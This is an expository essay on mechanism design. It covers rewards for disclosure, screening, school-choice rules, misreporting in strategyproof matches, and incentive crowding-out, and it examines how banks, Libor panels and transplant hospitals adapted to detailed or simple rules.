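Outside the procurement auction, participants pay for one another's rewards and may regret joining. Suppose that before A spoke, B's value for the paving machine could have been anything from nothing to $10,000. A's reward then rises to $20,000, which is what A would have gained by staying silent if B had bid nothing. B pays $40,000 for a machine worth $30,000 to it. The mechanism therefore has to hold participants to a commitment whose consequences they couldn't foresee. Pram and Schipper compare this to enlisting in the military, where the penalty for desertion was often death.

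Participants in the model also never suspect that someone else knows more than they do, though a real firm might. If A mentions the siding and B mentions groundwater in the same round, neither firm alone has listed everything, so A loses the contract and gets no reward. A firm that expects this might do better to wait until the others have spoken. Pram and Schipper don't model participants who suspect gaps in their own awareness, and leave that to later work.

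Suppose a firm knows that its patching compound kills fish. If the city takes part in the general mechanism and values the fish, the firm can admit the problem, lose the contract and still receive what it might have earned by staying silent. The procurement auction would not protect the fish, because it always gives the job to the firm with the lowest cost. Neither mechanism can reveal a danger that no participant has thought of, so the city would still need the right to stop the work.

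### When there is only one supplier

Often a buyer deals with a single supplier and has promised no reward for new information. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who uses screening: she offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a payment, so that suppliers with different costs will choose different contracts. She is unaware of some of the costs the supplier might have, and the supplier can tell her about them before she writes the menu.

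If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, any supplier with one of those costs will tell her, because it would lose money on every contract in her original menu. Suppliers with lower costs often gain from telling her too, since they look better by comparison. But they may stay silent if they think she will treat the disclosure as a sign of high costs and stop offering contracts designed for low-cost suppliers. In an example with five possible costs, the lowest-cost supplier earns 278.98 by staying silent and 277.92 by telling her.

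If the buyer has overlooked only low costs, no supplier tells her about them. Suppose a city buying gravel believes the supplier's cost is either $20 or $30 a tonne. It offers $2,500 for 100 tonnes or $1,500 for 50 tonnes. A supplier with a cost of $20 takes the larger contract and earns $500, the same as it would earn from the smaller one. A supplier with a cost of $10, which the city has never considered, also takes the larger contract and earns $1,500.

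If the city learned that a supplier's cost could be $10, it would worry about overpaying a supplier with that cost. The more gravel the city buys under the contracts meant for expensive suppliers, the more it has to pay a cheap supplier not to choose one of those contracts. It might therefore reduce the quantities in its original contracts from 100 and 50 tonnes to 80 and 30. The $10 supplier would then earn $1,100 instead of $1,500, and the $20 supplier $300 instead of $500. The $30 supplier would break even in either case.

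By this reasoning, a city negotiating with one contractor will probably hear about the bomb, which raises costs, but not about a trick that would make the job cheaper.

### Giving an expert a veto

A designer can sometimes get a single expert to reveal new ideas by making a promise in advance, even without offering money. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2023) gives the example of an investor and a broker. The investor has never thought about exchange rates, which are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, so he can only choose one asset for both cases. The broker knows about exchange rates but prefers assets that pay her a higher commission. The table shows three of the possible plans, with the payoffs from Piermont's example.

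| Asset if the rate is favourable | Asset if the rate is unfavourable | Investor's average payoff | Broker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | Beta | 3 | 2 |
| Alpha | Beta | 5 | 1 |
| Gamma | Beta | 4 | 3 |

Without the broker's help, the investor chooses beta. The broker doesn't tell him about exchange rates because, if he knew about them and could choose freely, he would switch to alpha when the rate was favourable, and her payoff would fall from 2 to 1.

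Now suppose the investor promises to keep his current plan unless the broker agrees to replace it. After she tells him about exchange rates, he looks for the best plan that gives her at least 2. He proposes gamma for a favourable rate and beta for an unfavourable one, and both of them gain. They repeat the process until she has nothing new to reveal.

The broker can gain from this process by revealing things slowly. If the investor also hadn't heard of beta, he would start with alpha in both cases, which gives him 2 and her nothing. If she revealed everything at once, he would choose the plan that gives him 5 and her 1. She does better by revealing beta first, which raises her payoff to 2, and then exchange rates, which raises it to 3. The investor ends up with 4 instead of 5.

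Piermont proves that any method that gets the expert to reveal everything leads to the same outcomes as a process of this kind. A designer who can't credibly give the expert a veto therefore can't guarantee full disclosure. Piermont doubts that a politician drafting a law could credibly promise a scientific adviser a veto. If the designer can make that promise, he can do as well as possible in the worst case without guessing what the expert is hiding. In each round, he can propose the best plan available as if the expert had nothing more to reveal. Purdue University's *Economics Seminar Series with Evan Piermont* describes a newer version, in which the decision maker adds options to a shortlist after each disclosure and the expert makes the final choice from it.

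The method can fail when each side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the designer and the expert each have an idea that is worth 1 to themselves and 2 to the other. If both reveal their ideas, the one whose idea the mechanism selects would have done better to hide it, because the mechanism would then have selected the other idea. Pram and Schipper's result covers firms that each know something different, but their mechanism can use money, and each firm in their model believes that nobody knows more than it does.

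### Bug bounties and adversarial testing

A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its software, also rewards people for pointing out something the designer missed. The reasoning behind Pram and Schipper's reward suggests that a bounty should at least match what the finder could gain by not reporting the flaw, which might be a lot if a criminal would buy it. Their proof doesn't cover bounties, however.

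Herweg and Schmidt's (2020) procurement design is probably a closer match, because sellers report flaws in the buyer's plans and an industry expert checks the cost of fixing them. Francetich and Schipper point out that this depends on being able to verify the flaws, and that buyers and contractors often disagree about them in practice.

In adversarial testing, a designer pays people to attack her own system in search of problems nobody has found yet, whereas Pram and Schipper's reward draws out what participants already know.

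## Do people respond to incentives as the designs assume?

A reward for honesty works only if people notice that honesty is in their interest. In laboratory tests of procedures like Maskin and Tirole's, many buyers lied even when everyone knew what the good was worth. But few people will ever face a procedure that elaborate. School admissions are a better test, because ordinary families take part and care a lot about the result.

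### How Boston's old rule rewarded strategy

Until 2005, Boston asked families to rank up to five public schools. Each school gave priority to children with a sibling there and, for half the seats, to children who lived nearby. A lottery broke ties. Each school gave its seats to the children who had ranked it first, in priority order, and those assignments were final. Any seats left went to children who had ranked the school second, then third, and so on.

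Suppose Park, Hill and Mill are schools with one seat each, and Ana, Ben and Cara all like Park best, Hill second and Mill least. Ben has the highest priority at Park, and Ana has priority over Cara at Hill. If all three rank the schools honestly, Ben gets Park. Ana and Cara then both ask for Hill, and Ana gets it. But if Cara pretends that Hill is her first choice, she gets the seat before the school considers Ana. Ana then ends up at Mill, although she had priority over Cara at Hill.

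Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, removes this problem by making every seat provisional. Each child applies to their first choice, and each school holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected children apply to their next choice, and that school compares them with the children it is already holding. If Cara puts Hill first, Hill holds her only until Park rejects Ana and Ana applies there. The seats become final when there are no more rejections.

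| Rule | Cara's stated first choice | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston's old rule | Park (honest) | Hill | Park | Mill |
| Boston's old rule | Hill | Mill | Park | Hill |
| Deferred acceptance | Park (honest) | Hill | Park | Mill |
| Deferred acceptance | Hill | Hill | Park | Mill |

Under deferred acceptance, a child loses nothing by trying for a popular school first, so ranking schools honestly is the best strategy whatever other families do.

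Many Boston parents understood the old rule well. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes a parents' group that advised its members to put a less popular school second as a "safe" choice. In its own guide, the district also suggested considering less popular schools. The Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school with 50 places, was the first choice of 151 families but the second choice of only 45.

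Other parents did not understand the rule, or did not know which schools were popular. If a school has more first-choice applicants than seats, ranking it second always wastes that choice. Researchers can find this mistake in the records without knowing what the families really wanted. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that 2,910 of 15,135 students had put two such schools at the top of their lists. Of these, 782 ended up without a place, and 63 of them would have got a school on their list if they had left out the second one. That number is small, but it covers the harm from only one kind of mistake.

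The district usually measured success by the share of children who got the school they had listed first, which was between 77% and 86% in the main entry grades. That share did not show any of this, since some families had listed a school first only because they thought they could get it.

In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, argued that this would let families safely list their true choices, and that a strategyproof rule "levels the playing field" for parents who don't strategise well. The committee could instead have chosen another strategyproof rule, which lets children trade priorities, but officials were uneasy about a family trading away a priority it had because of a sibling.

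In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) worked out who had gained from the old rule. In their model, some students always report honestly and others choose their best strategy. The old rule then has the same effect as moving honest students below strategic ones in the priority order, as happened to Ana at Hill. In the old rule's best equilibrium, every strategic student does at least as well as under deferred acceptance.

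But honest families sometimes do better under the old rule. If Cara had really liked Hill best, an honest list would have won her the seat under the old rule, while deferred acceptance would have given it to Ana. *Playing on a Level Field* (2018) studies large markets in which many children share the same priority, and finds that many honest students prefer the old rule and many strategic ones prefer deferred acceptance. According to *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024), if students under the old rule start out pessimistic about their chances and keep adjusting to the latest results, they may cycle indefinitely between outcomes that are worse for them than the outcome of deferred acceptance.

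### Misreporting when honesty is the best strategy

Boston's reform assumed that families would rank schools honestly once it was safe to do so. This is hard to test because researchers rarely know what people really want. Admission to psychology degrees in Israel is an exception. Since 2014, a version of deferred acceptance has assigned applicants to programmes, some of which offer the same place with and without a scholarship. Applicants rank the two options separately. The scholarships have no conditions, and nobody outside the system sees the lists, so almost everyone should rank the funded place higher.

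*"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, examines 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 on which applicants ranked an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The applicants were university graduates, and they had been told to rank honestly in every email and letter about the match. When the researchers asked those who had made this mistake why, the most common answers were that they had little chance of a funded place or wanted to improve their chances. Applicants whom no programme wanted were about twice as likely to make the mistake, so it usually didn't affect the result. Of 130 people who made it, between three and ten lost a scholarship.

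The mistake was more expensive in Hungary, where a similar system assigns about 100,000 college applicants a year. *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) found that 11% of applicants gave up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices changed the outcome, so one or two in every hundred applicants lost an average of $6,600 by misreporting.

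People seem to make this mistake when they expect it to be harmless. In 2012 the Hungarian government sharply cut the number of waivers in business, law and social sciences. An earlier version of the study, Shorrer and Sóvágó's *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2018), reports that mistakes in these fields more than quadrupled as a result. So applicants were responding to incentives, but many misjudged their chances. Richer applicants made more of these mistakes, and the waivers they lost tended to go to poorer applicants.

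Experience with a system does not eliminate misreporting. The American residency match, which assigns new doctors to hospitals, has used a form of deferred acceptance in which applicants propose since 1998. Simulations suggest that at most nine applicants a year, out of more than 20,000, could gain by misreporting their preferences. In *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Rees-Jones (2016) surveyed 579 students at 23 medical schools just after they had submitted their lists. Of these students, 17% said their list did not show their true preferences, but only 5% said they had misreported for strategic reasons. Many of the others mentioned family or location, and may have thought "true preferences" meant the quality of the programme.

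A survey can't check such answers, so Rees-Jones and Skowronek gave 1,714 medical students a paid task days after their own match (*An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, 2018). Each student ranked five imaginary hospitals and received a gift card worth between $7.50 and $50, depending on which hospital accepted them, or $5 if none did. The task used the same algorithm as the real match, yet 23.3% of students failed to rank all five hospitals in order of value. These students earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the others. Misreporting explains only part of this gap, because the researchers assigned each student a random test score, and students with low scores both earned less and misreported more.

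Some of these students might have been trying to avoid disappointment, in which case putting a likely hospital first would not be a mistake. To test this, the researchers asked half the students to name the hospital they expected to get, and then had them rank the five. Asking the question made no difference to how honestly students ranked the hospitals.

Students who had read the advice on the match's website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank honestly, although people who look for advice may differ in other ways. Women were 8 points more likely than men to misreport. Once the researchers allowed for other differences, overconfident students were more likely to be honest, perhaps because they never thought of settling for less. So even a strategyproof rule can favour people for reasons unrelated to merit or need.

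### Making honesty obvious

In a second-price auction, a firm can do no better than to bid its true value, but it has to work this out. Li (2017) proposed a stricter standard in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. An honest strategy is obviously dominant if, at every point where a participant could first depart from it, the best possible result of any departure is no better than the worst possible result of staying honest. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if it gives every participant such a strategy.

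Suppose a road roller is worth $10,000 to a firm, and the price in an open auction rises until only one bidder is left. If the firm quits at $7,000, it gains nothing, and if it stays in until $10,000, the worst it can do is also gain nothing. Above $10,000, staying in can only lose money, so the firm can decide when to quit without thinking about what its rivals might do.

A sealed bid requires more thought. The firm might win and pay only $5,000 if it bids $11,000, and it might lose if it bids $10,000. The best result of bidding higher is therefore better than the worst result of bidding honestly. To see that the higher bid is still a bad idea, the firm has to compare the two bids case by case and notice that $10,000 would also have won at a price of $5,000. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who can't make such comparisons would still recognise it as best.

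This standard also helps when participants don't trust the designer. In a sealed-bid auction, a firm that suspects the seller of adding fake bids has reason to bid less than its value. In the open auction, the seller could still push the price up, but the firm's best strategy would still be to stay in until the price reached $10,000. Suppose a designer can make each participant only promises that the participant could catch her breaking. Li proved that the only rules she can then carry out are the obviously strategyproof ones.

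Li tested three pairs of mechanisms in a laboratory. Both mechanisms in a pair should have led to the same result, but only one was obviously strategyproof. People followed the best strategy significantly more often in that one, even after five rounds of practice. In one pair, four people with different priority scores chose among four cash prizes. When they submitted ranked lists, 29% of the lists put the prizes in the wrong order, and 36% of rounds ended with the wrong result. When they took turns choosing from the remaining prizes, about 7% of rounds ended with the wrong result.

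The reason for the improvement in auctions is less clear. A later experiment in Berlin repeated Li's sealed and rising-price auctions and added versions in between. In one, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising price determine the result. After the first few rounds, this alone produced about half of the total reduction in mistakes. Bidding live added only about 12%, which could have been chance, and most of the rest came from seeing how many rivals were still in. In theory, neither watching the price rise nor seeing how many rivals remain should matter. A designer who must use sealed bids can therefore probably prevent many mistakes by letting people practise and watch the results. This matters most for families, who may apply for a school place only once or twice and can't learn from earlier rounds.

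School districts cannot switch to an obviously strategyproof version of deferred acceptance, because none exists. Rees-Jones and Skowronek cite a proof by Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski that no obviously strategyproof mechanism can always produce stable results, in which no child loses a seat to someone with lower priority. A district has to allow some violations of priority or accept that some families will need help.

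### When payment weakens other motives

The medical students wanted the larger gift card but misunderstood how to get it. A different problem arises when a payment changes what people want to do. The best-known example comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to wait with them.

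The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents almost doubled at the six centres, with no such rise at the other four. The six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had under the fine.

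Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a favour that they should not abuse. The fine turned it into a service with a price, and a cheap one, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Alternatively, because the contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness, some parents may have feared that the centre would eventually refuse to take their child, then taken the small fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen. This second explanation doesn't require any change in parents' sense of duty. It also fits the fact that lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents had already learned that the centre was lenient. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and six centres are a small basis for a general rule.

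Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) tests the effect of payment size more directly. They gave 160 students a fixed fee to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students with no further reward got 28.4 right on average. Those also paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got 23.1, and those paid one shekel got 34.7. Tripling the reward to three shekels made no further difference. In a second experiment, pairs of teenagers collected money for charity from door to door. Unpaid pairs raised about 239 shekels, while pairs on a 1% commission raised 154. Pairs on a 10% commission raised 219, which was much closer to the unpaid result but no better than it.

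Psychologists have found similar effects under particular conditions. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 128 experiments in 1999 and found that expected rewards, such as money or prizes, made people less likely to continue an interesting activity in their own time. Praise made them more likely to continue, and unexpected rewards had no effect. Employers usually care more about what people do while the reward lasts. Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014) reviewed forty years of research on performance and found that people's own interest still mattered when they were paid. Interest predicted the quality of their work better than incentives did, while incentives were better at predicting quantity.

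Blood donation shows how much the form of a reward can matter. In a Swedish experiment that Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson published in 2008, 52% of women offered nothing agreed to a health check to become donors, compared with 30% of those offered about $7 and 53% of those who could give the money to charity. The payment had no significant effect on men. But when Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) reviewed studies of actual donations, they found that 18 of 19 rewards had increased them. Most of these rewards were gifts or benefits such as gift cards, T-shirts or a day off work.

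Defenders of incentives can therefore reply that most of the failures involve payments that were very small or sent the wrong message. The intelligence test and the blood drives support this reply, as does the bonus for Pakistani health workers, which had no detectable effect on their other tasks. The charity collectors fit it less well, because even a 10% commission did not help. A designer should probably worry most when people already do the job out of goodwill and the payment is too small to replace that goodwill.

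### What this means for the designs

On this evidence, strategyproof rules work better than the rules they replaced, but less well than theory predicted. About 80% of the Israeli lists contained no obvious mistake, and an honest applicant no longer loses a place because someone else was better at strategy. But designers should expect some people to misreport, and should prevent the mistakes they can. For example, the Israeli form could have placed each funded option above its unfunded version unless the applicant asked otherwise. Officials should also be careful when they use the lists to judge which schools are popular, since applicants tend to leave out schools they don't expect to get into. Procedures that rely on people thinking several moves ahead about challenges and fines look much weaker.

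Evidence from Boston confirms Frankel and Kartik's assumption that some people are much better at gaming than others. Their model also assumes that people change their data only when they gain by it, but many applicants in Israel and Hungary changed theirs with nothing to gain. Designers who expect manipulation are safer measuring how people respond, as the researchers in Kenya did, than calculating how they ought to.

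The evidence especially strengthens the case against small bonuses. In the earlier example of a road firm that already cared about both potholes and drains, a bonus of 0.2 raised the net value of its work from 0.88 to 0.89. If the bonus also weakened the firm's own motives by a fifth, the net value would fall to 0.86, so the city would do better to pay no bonus.

Paying a contractor a share of the savings can still work when the contractor makes modest mistakes. Under the half share from Carroll's model, a contractor that misjudges its options and settles for a profit of $20,000 instead of $25,000 still leaves the city with at least $20,000. A bonus with a threshold offers less protection, since a contractor that would narrowly miss the threshold has no reason to save anything.

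Cancelling the fine at the day-care centres did not bring back the parents' old habits. Designers who plan to try a rule and revise it later may therefore be unable to undo its effects. Those who rely on goodwill should test a new payment on a few people first.

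## Are detailed rules harder to game than simple ones?

People misread even rules designed to make honesty easy, which is one reason to keep rules simple. Another is that every added detail gives an agent one more figure to manipulate. But a rule can also be too simple. Suppose a city pays a road firm $60 for every hole it fills, and a shallow hole costs the firm $40 to fill while a deep one costs $90. The firm will fill the shallow holes and leave the deep ones. If the city instead paid $50 for shallow holes and $100 for deep ones, the firm would profit from filling both. But if the firm reports the depth itself, it could call every shallow hole deep and earn $60 on each instead of $10.

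Theory supports both sides. A designer who knows what the agent can do may gain a lot from a complicated contract, but if she doesn't know, Carroll's linear contracts give her the best guaranteed payoff. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued in 2001 that coarse rules can be better than refined ones when enforcement is difficult. Bank regulation, interest-rate benchmarks and transplant waiting lists provide practical evidence, because in all three people adapted to the rules and the designers then had to rewrite them.

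### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, who bear losses first. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue failing banks, so banks have reason to take more risk and hold less capital than is good for everyone else. Regulators therefore require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital.

The Basel I agreement of 1988 sorted assets into a few groups with fixed risk weights. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, and banks needed capital equal to 8% of the weighted total, or €8 for every €100 they lent to any company. Risky companies paid more interest, and lending to them required no extra capital, so the rule encouraged banks to make these loans.

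Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks with approved models use their own estimate of the chance that a borrower would default within a year. If a bank estimates that chance at 0.38%, the risk weight on an unsecured loan is about 65%, and the bank must hold €5.20 of capital for every €100 it lends. If the true chance is 0.54%, the risk weight should be 76% and the bank should hold about €6.10. On €100 billion of such loans, the lower estimate reduces the capital requirement by roughly €900 million.

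Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared estimates with actual defaults in Germany from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the new approach, and these were mostly the largest banks. The table divides their model-based loans into four equal groups.

| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported | Capital per €100, using reported risk | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
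|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the capital these loans required by about €34.7 billion, or 76%. The gap was widest among the loans that looked safest, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital.

A recession could explain some of this, since models fitted to good years underestimate defaults in bad ones. But supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same banks also had loans whose estimates did not yet affect their capital requirements. Those estimates were close to actual default rates or slightly too high. When two banks lent to the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank where it determined capital requirements. Banks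 with less capital to spare also reported lower risk for the same firm.

The banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, a change supervisors would probably have noticed. The error was larger for loans they made after the reform. Models can use judgements about things like the quality of a firm's management, and a loan officer can leave out bad news without changing the model.

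Banks may also have underestimated risk unintentionally. If every bank's model makes random errors, a firm will tend to borrow from the bank whose model is too optimistic about it, so the recorded risk estimates will be too low. Behn and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the low estimates, because banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the risk. The researchers had to infer the interest rates, though, and could do so for only a small fraction of the loans. Either way, the banks had less capital to absorb losses than regulators intended.

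The detail had some value. The models that determined capital were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. They ranked borrowers well by risk but underestimated the overall level of risk.

### The leverage ratio as a backstop

A leverage ratio ignores risk weights and requires capital equal to a fixed share of a bank's total assets. The bank can't lower this requirement by changing a default estimate, and an outsider can check it without understanding a hundred models. But the leverage ratio faces the same old objection as Basel I. The Federal Reserve (2026) argues that when the leverage ratio is the binding requirement, it discourages banks from holding safe assets such as US Treasury securities, because these require as much capital as risky ones.

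Many regulators therefore want it only as a backstop, which applies when the risk-based requirement falls too low. A backstop limits extreme underreporting but misses moderate cases. Suppose the ratio is 3%. A bank that makes only the safest-looking German loans would need €3 of capital for every €100 of loans instead of €1.90, which is still less than half of the €6.10 that actual defaults would imply. The backstop would not affect a bank with equal amounts in the safest and riskiest groups, which would need €7.70 under its own estimates and €10.20 under actual default rates. Raising the ratio to 6.1% would close the gap for the first bank, but it would also make every bank hold €6.10 against €100 of Treasury securities.

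American regulators have recently relaxed the leverage ratio for the largest banks so that it acts mainly as a backstop, but in March 2026 they also proposed removing banks' own models from the requirements for credit risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), standard weights would instead vary with facts such as the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value, a household's repayment history and a company's assessed creditworthiness. An earlier proposal failed after opposition from Congress, banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors (Mayer Brown (2026), *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements*). On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*).

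The proposal would also end a check on banks' models. Large American banks now calculate their required capital in two ways and apply the higher result, as Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* explains. That check matters less once the models for loans are gone, but banks would keep their own models for trading losses. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* reports that the agencies rejected the international "output floor" for these models, which limits how far a model can push capital below the standard calculation. Supervisors can test trading models sooner than loan models, because trading losses appear within days while loan defaults can take years. Even so, the German evidence gives most reason for concern about the trading models.

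### Interest-rate benchmarks

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another without collateral. Every day a panel of banks reported their rates, and the administrator averaged them after discarding the highest and lowest. By one 2018 estimate, contracts worth about $200 trillion depended on the US dollar version of the rate.

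Discarding the highest and lowest reports and averaging the rest is a very simple rule, but a bank can still move the average with a report that is discarded. Suppose eight banks honestly report 2.00%, 2.01%, and so on up to 2.07%, and the administrator drops the top two and the bottom two. The average of the rest is 2.035%. If the bank at 2.05% reports 1.95% instead, the administrator discards that report, but the bank at 2.01% moves into the middle group and the average falls to 2.025%. If the bank at 2.04% also reports 1.95%, the average falls to 2.015%. A bank due to pay three months' interest on $100 billion at this rate saves $2.5 million for every hundredth of a percentage point the rate falls.

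Banks had two reasons to misreport. During the financial crisis, reporting a low rate made a bank look sound. Over many years, traders also asked colleagues to report rates that would help their positions, and one wrote that he "would like setting to be as low as possible". A bank lost nothing by misreporting unless somebody discovered it. By February 2017, one US regulator had fined dealers $5.29 billion for manipulating Libor and similar benchmarks.

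International guidelines published in 2013 called for benchmarks based on real trades or firm offers to trade. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, worked out how an administrator should weight such trades. She can't fine or pay anyone, and she sees only each trade's price X and size s. She estimates the true value as the sum of f(s) × X over all trades, and chooses the weights f(s) to minimise the average squared error. The weights must add up to 1 on average.

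A trader can move the benchmark by trading at a false price, for example by buying above the market price. Suppose he holds contracts that pay him R for each point the benchmark rises. If he overpays by z on a trade of size s, he gains R × f(s) × z on the contracts and loses γ × s × z on the trade, where γ is the cost per unit. He will do it if

R × f(s) > γ × s.

If everyone were honest, equal weights would be best because, in the model, small trades are as informative as large ones. But equal weights let a trader move the benchmark with a small, cheap trade. Oil traders reportedly did something similar when they lowered the published price by offering a small amount at a loss, then bought shiploads. A robust benchmark must therefore give small trades almost no weight.

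The best weights rise with trade size and then level off, so that all large trades count about equally. If the weights kept rising, the traders with the most to gain would make the largest trades and dominate the result.

One of Duffie and Dworczak's examples has ten traders, trade sizes from 0 to 1, γ equal to 1 and R anywhere from −5 to 5. The table adds results for equal weights, calculated from the same figures.

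| Weights | Traders who manipulate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, if everyone is honest | None | 0.10 |
| Equal, once traders respond | All | 0.20 |
| Rising with size throughout, at s/5 | None | 0.167 |
| Rising at s/4 up to size 0.5, then flat | 20% | 0.160 |

The last rule tolerates some false prices, but it is more accurate than the rule that stops all manipulation. To make everyone honest, the administrator has to put heavy weight on a few large trades and neglect the information in the rest.

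Stopping all manipulation is possible here only because no trader has too much at stake. In general, the largest R must be no greater than γ times the expected total volume of trade. Libor could not meet this condition, because the contracts tied to it were far larger than the underlying interbank loans. No weighting formula can make up for a market with hardly any trades. In 2017 the head of Britain's financial regulator warned that, for this reason, Libor might not survive beyond 2021. Markets have since moved to rates based on large volumes of actual overnight borrowing, such as SOFR in the United States.

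The shaped weights also work only if each trader's trades are combined into a single total. Under the last rule in the table, a trade of size 1 has a weight of 0.125, but splitting it in half would double its total weight. Duffie and Dworczak show that if the administrator can't detect or prevent splitting, the best linear rule weights every trade in proportion to its size. This is the volume-weighted average price, which many exchanges already used. It is easier to manipulate with a very large trade, but nobody gains by splitting or combining trades. *Robust benchmark design* (2021), the published version, adds a result on collusion between traders that also supports volume weighting.

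The model leaves out rules that treat unusual prices differently, such as taking the median. Other researchers have argued that a median would greatly reduce the incentive to manipulate, but it remains unclear how accurate the median would be once traders respond to it.

### Priority for heart transplants

American hospitals have fewer donor hearts than patients who need them, and the national allocation system tries to give hearts first to those most likely to die waiting. That risk can't be observed directly, so the system has long relied partly on which treatment a patient is receiving. *Recent advances in heart transplantation* lists the old three-tier rules, under which several treatments could qualify a patient for the top tier. These included a balloon pump, which is a temporary device that doctors insert through an artery, and ECMO, a machine outside the body that pumps blood and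 adds oxygen to it. Most patients ended up in the top tier, so the tiers did little to distinguish very urgent patients from urgent ones.

In October 2018 the system changed to six tiers. According to *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, the change aimed to distinguish better among the sickest patients, share hearts over wider areas, and standardise definitions so that hospitals would classify similar patients alike. Patients on temporary devices could now qualify for tier 1 or 2. Stable patients with a durable pump, an implant that lets people live at home, fell from the second-highest priority to tier 4.

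Treatment changed in line with the tiers. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* cites several studies that found that the use of durable pumps among waiting patients fell significantly, while the use of balloon pumps and ECMO rose. A balloon pump is a tempting way to qualify a patient for tier 2. *Special Considerations for Advanced Heart Failure Surgeries* describes it as inexpensive and easy to insert, though it moves only about half a litre of blood a minute, compared with up to ten litres for ECMO.

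This could have happened without doctors exaggerating how ill their patients were. The policy deliberately gave stable patients lower priority because better durable pumps had made waiting safer for them. And if a patient on a temporary device can expect a heart soon, a doctor has a good medical reason to avoid a major operation to implant a durable pump. Most patients in the top tiers also need test results showing that the heart isn't supplying the body with enough blood, so a device alone doesn't qualify them. But even honest doctors were choosing treatments partly for their effect on the waiting list, so the use of a balloon pump was no longer the same evidence of severe illness that it had been before 2018.

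Hospitals can also ask a regional board to place a patient in a higher tier than the criteria allow. The designers hoped that more tiers would make these exceptions rarer, but *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* reports that 38.6% of 26,300 candidates used them between October 2018 and September 2024, and that the boards denied fewer than 5% of requests. The boards review requests retrospectively, and *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that patients often receive a heart before the review.

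Exceptions exist because no list of criteria covers every dangerous condition, so a high approval rate could mean that hospitals mostly ask for them when they should. The evidence is mixed. Some studies found that patients with exceptions were significantly less likely to die while waiting than others in the same tier. But Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues note that results for the top two tiers vary (*Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*, 2023).

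The main reform since then restores some priority to durable pumps. Patients will move to tier 3 after six years on one and to tier 2 after eight. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* reports that many patients, advocacy groups and hospitals considered this too long, because serious complications are likely before then. Time on a pump is hard to fake, which is an advantage over basing priority on the choice of device. But a benefit six years away will hardly influence a doctor deciding between a durable pump and a balloon pump.

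### When detail helps

Libor was simple and easy to rig, so simplicity alone offers little protection. In both Libor and the German models, the party with a stake in the answer supplied the figures. German banks that chose the more advanced version of the system estimated how much they would lose in a default as well as the chance of one. Their loans had lower risk weights and higher actual losses than loans under the basic version. The numbers were too small to confirm this pattern after adjusting for differences between banks and firms, but it is what one would expect if each extra estimate gives the bank another way to save capital.

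The proposed American weights are detailed too, but many of the details are harder for a bank to misstate. Whether a household has missed payments is a matter of fact, and an independent valuer can check the price of a home. Likewise, paying more for deep potholes in the city works well if an engineer measures them.

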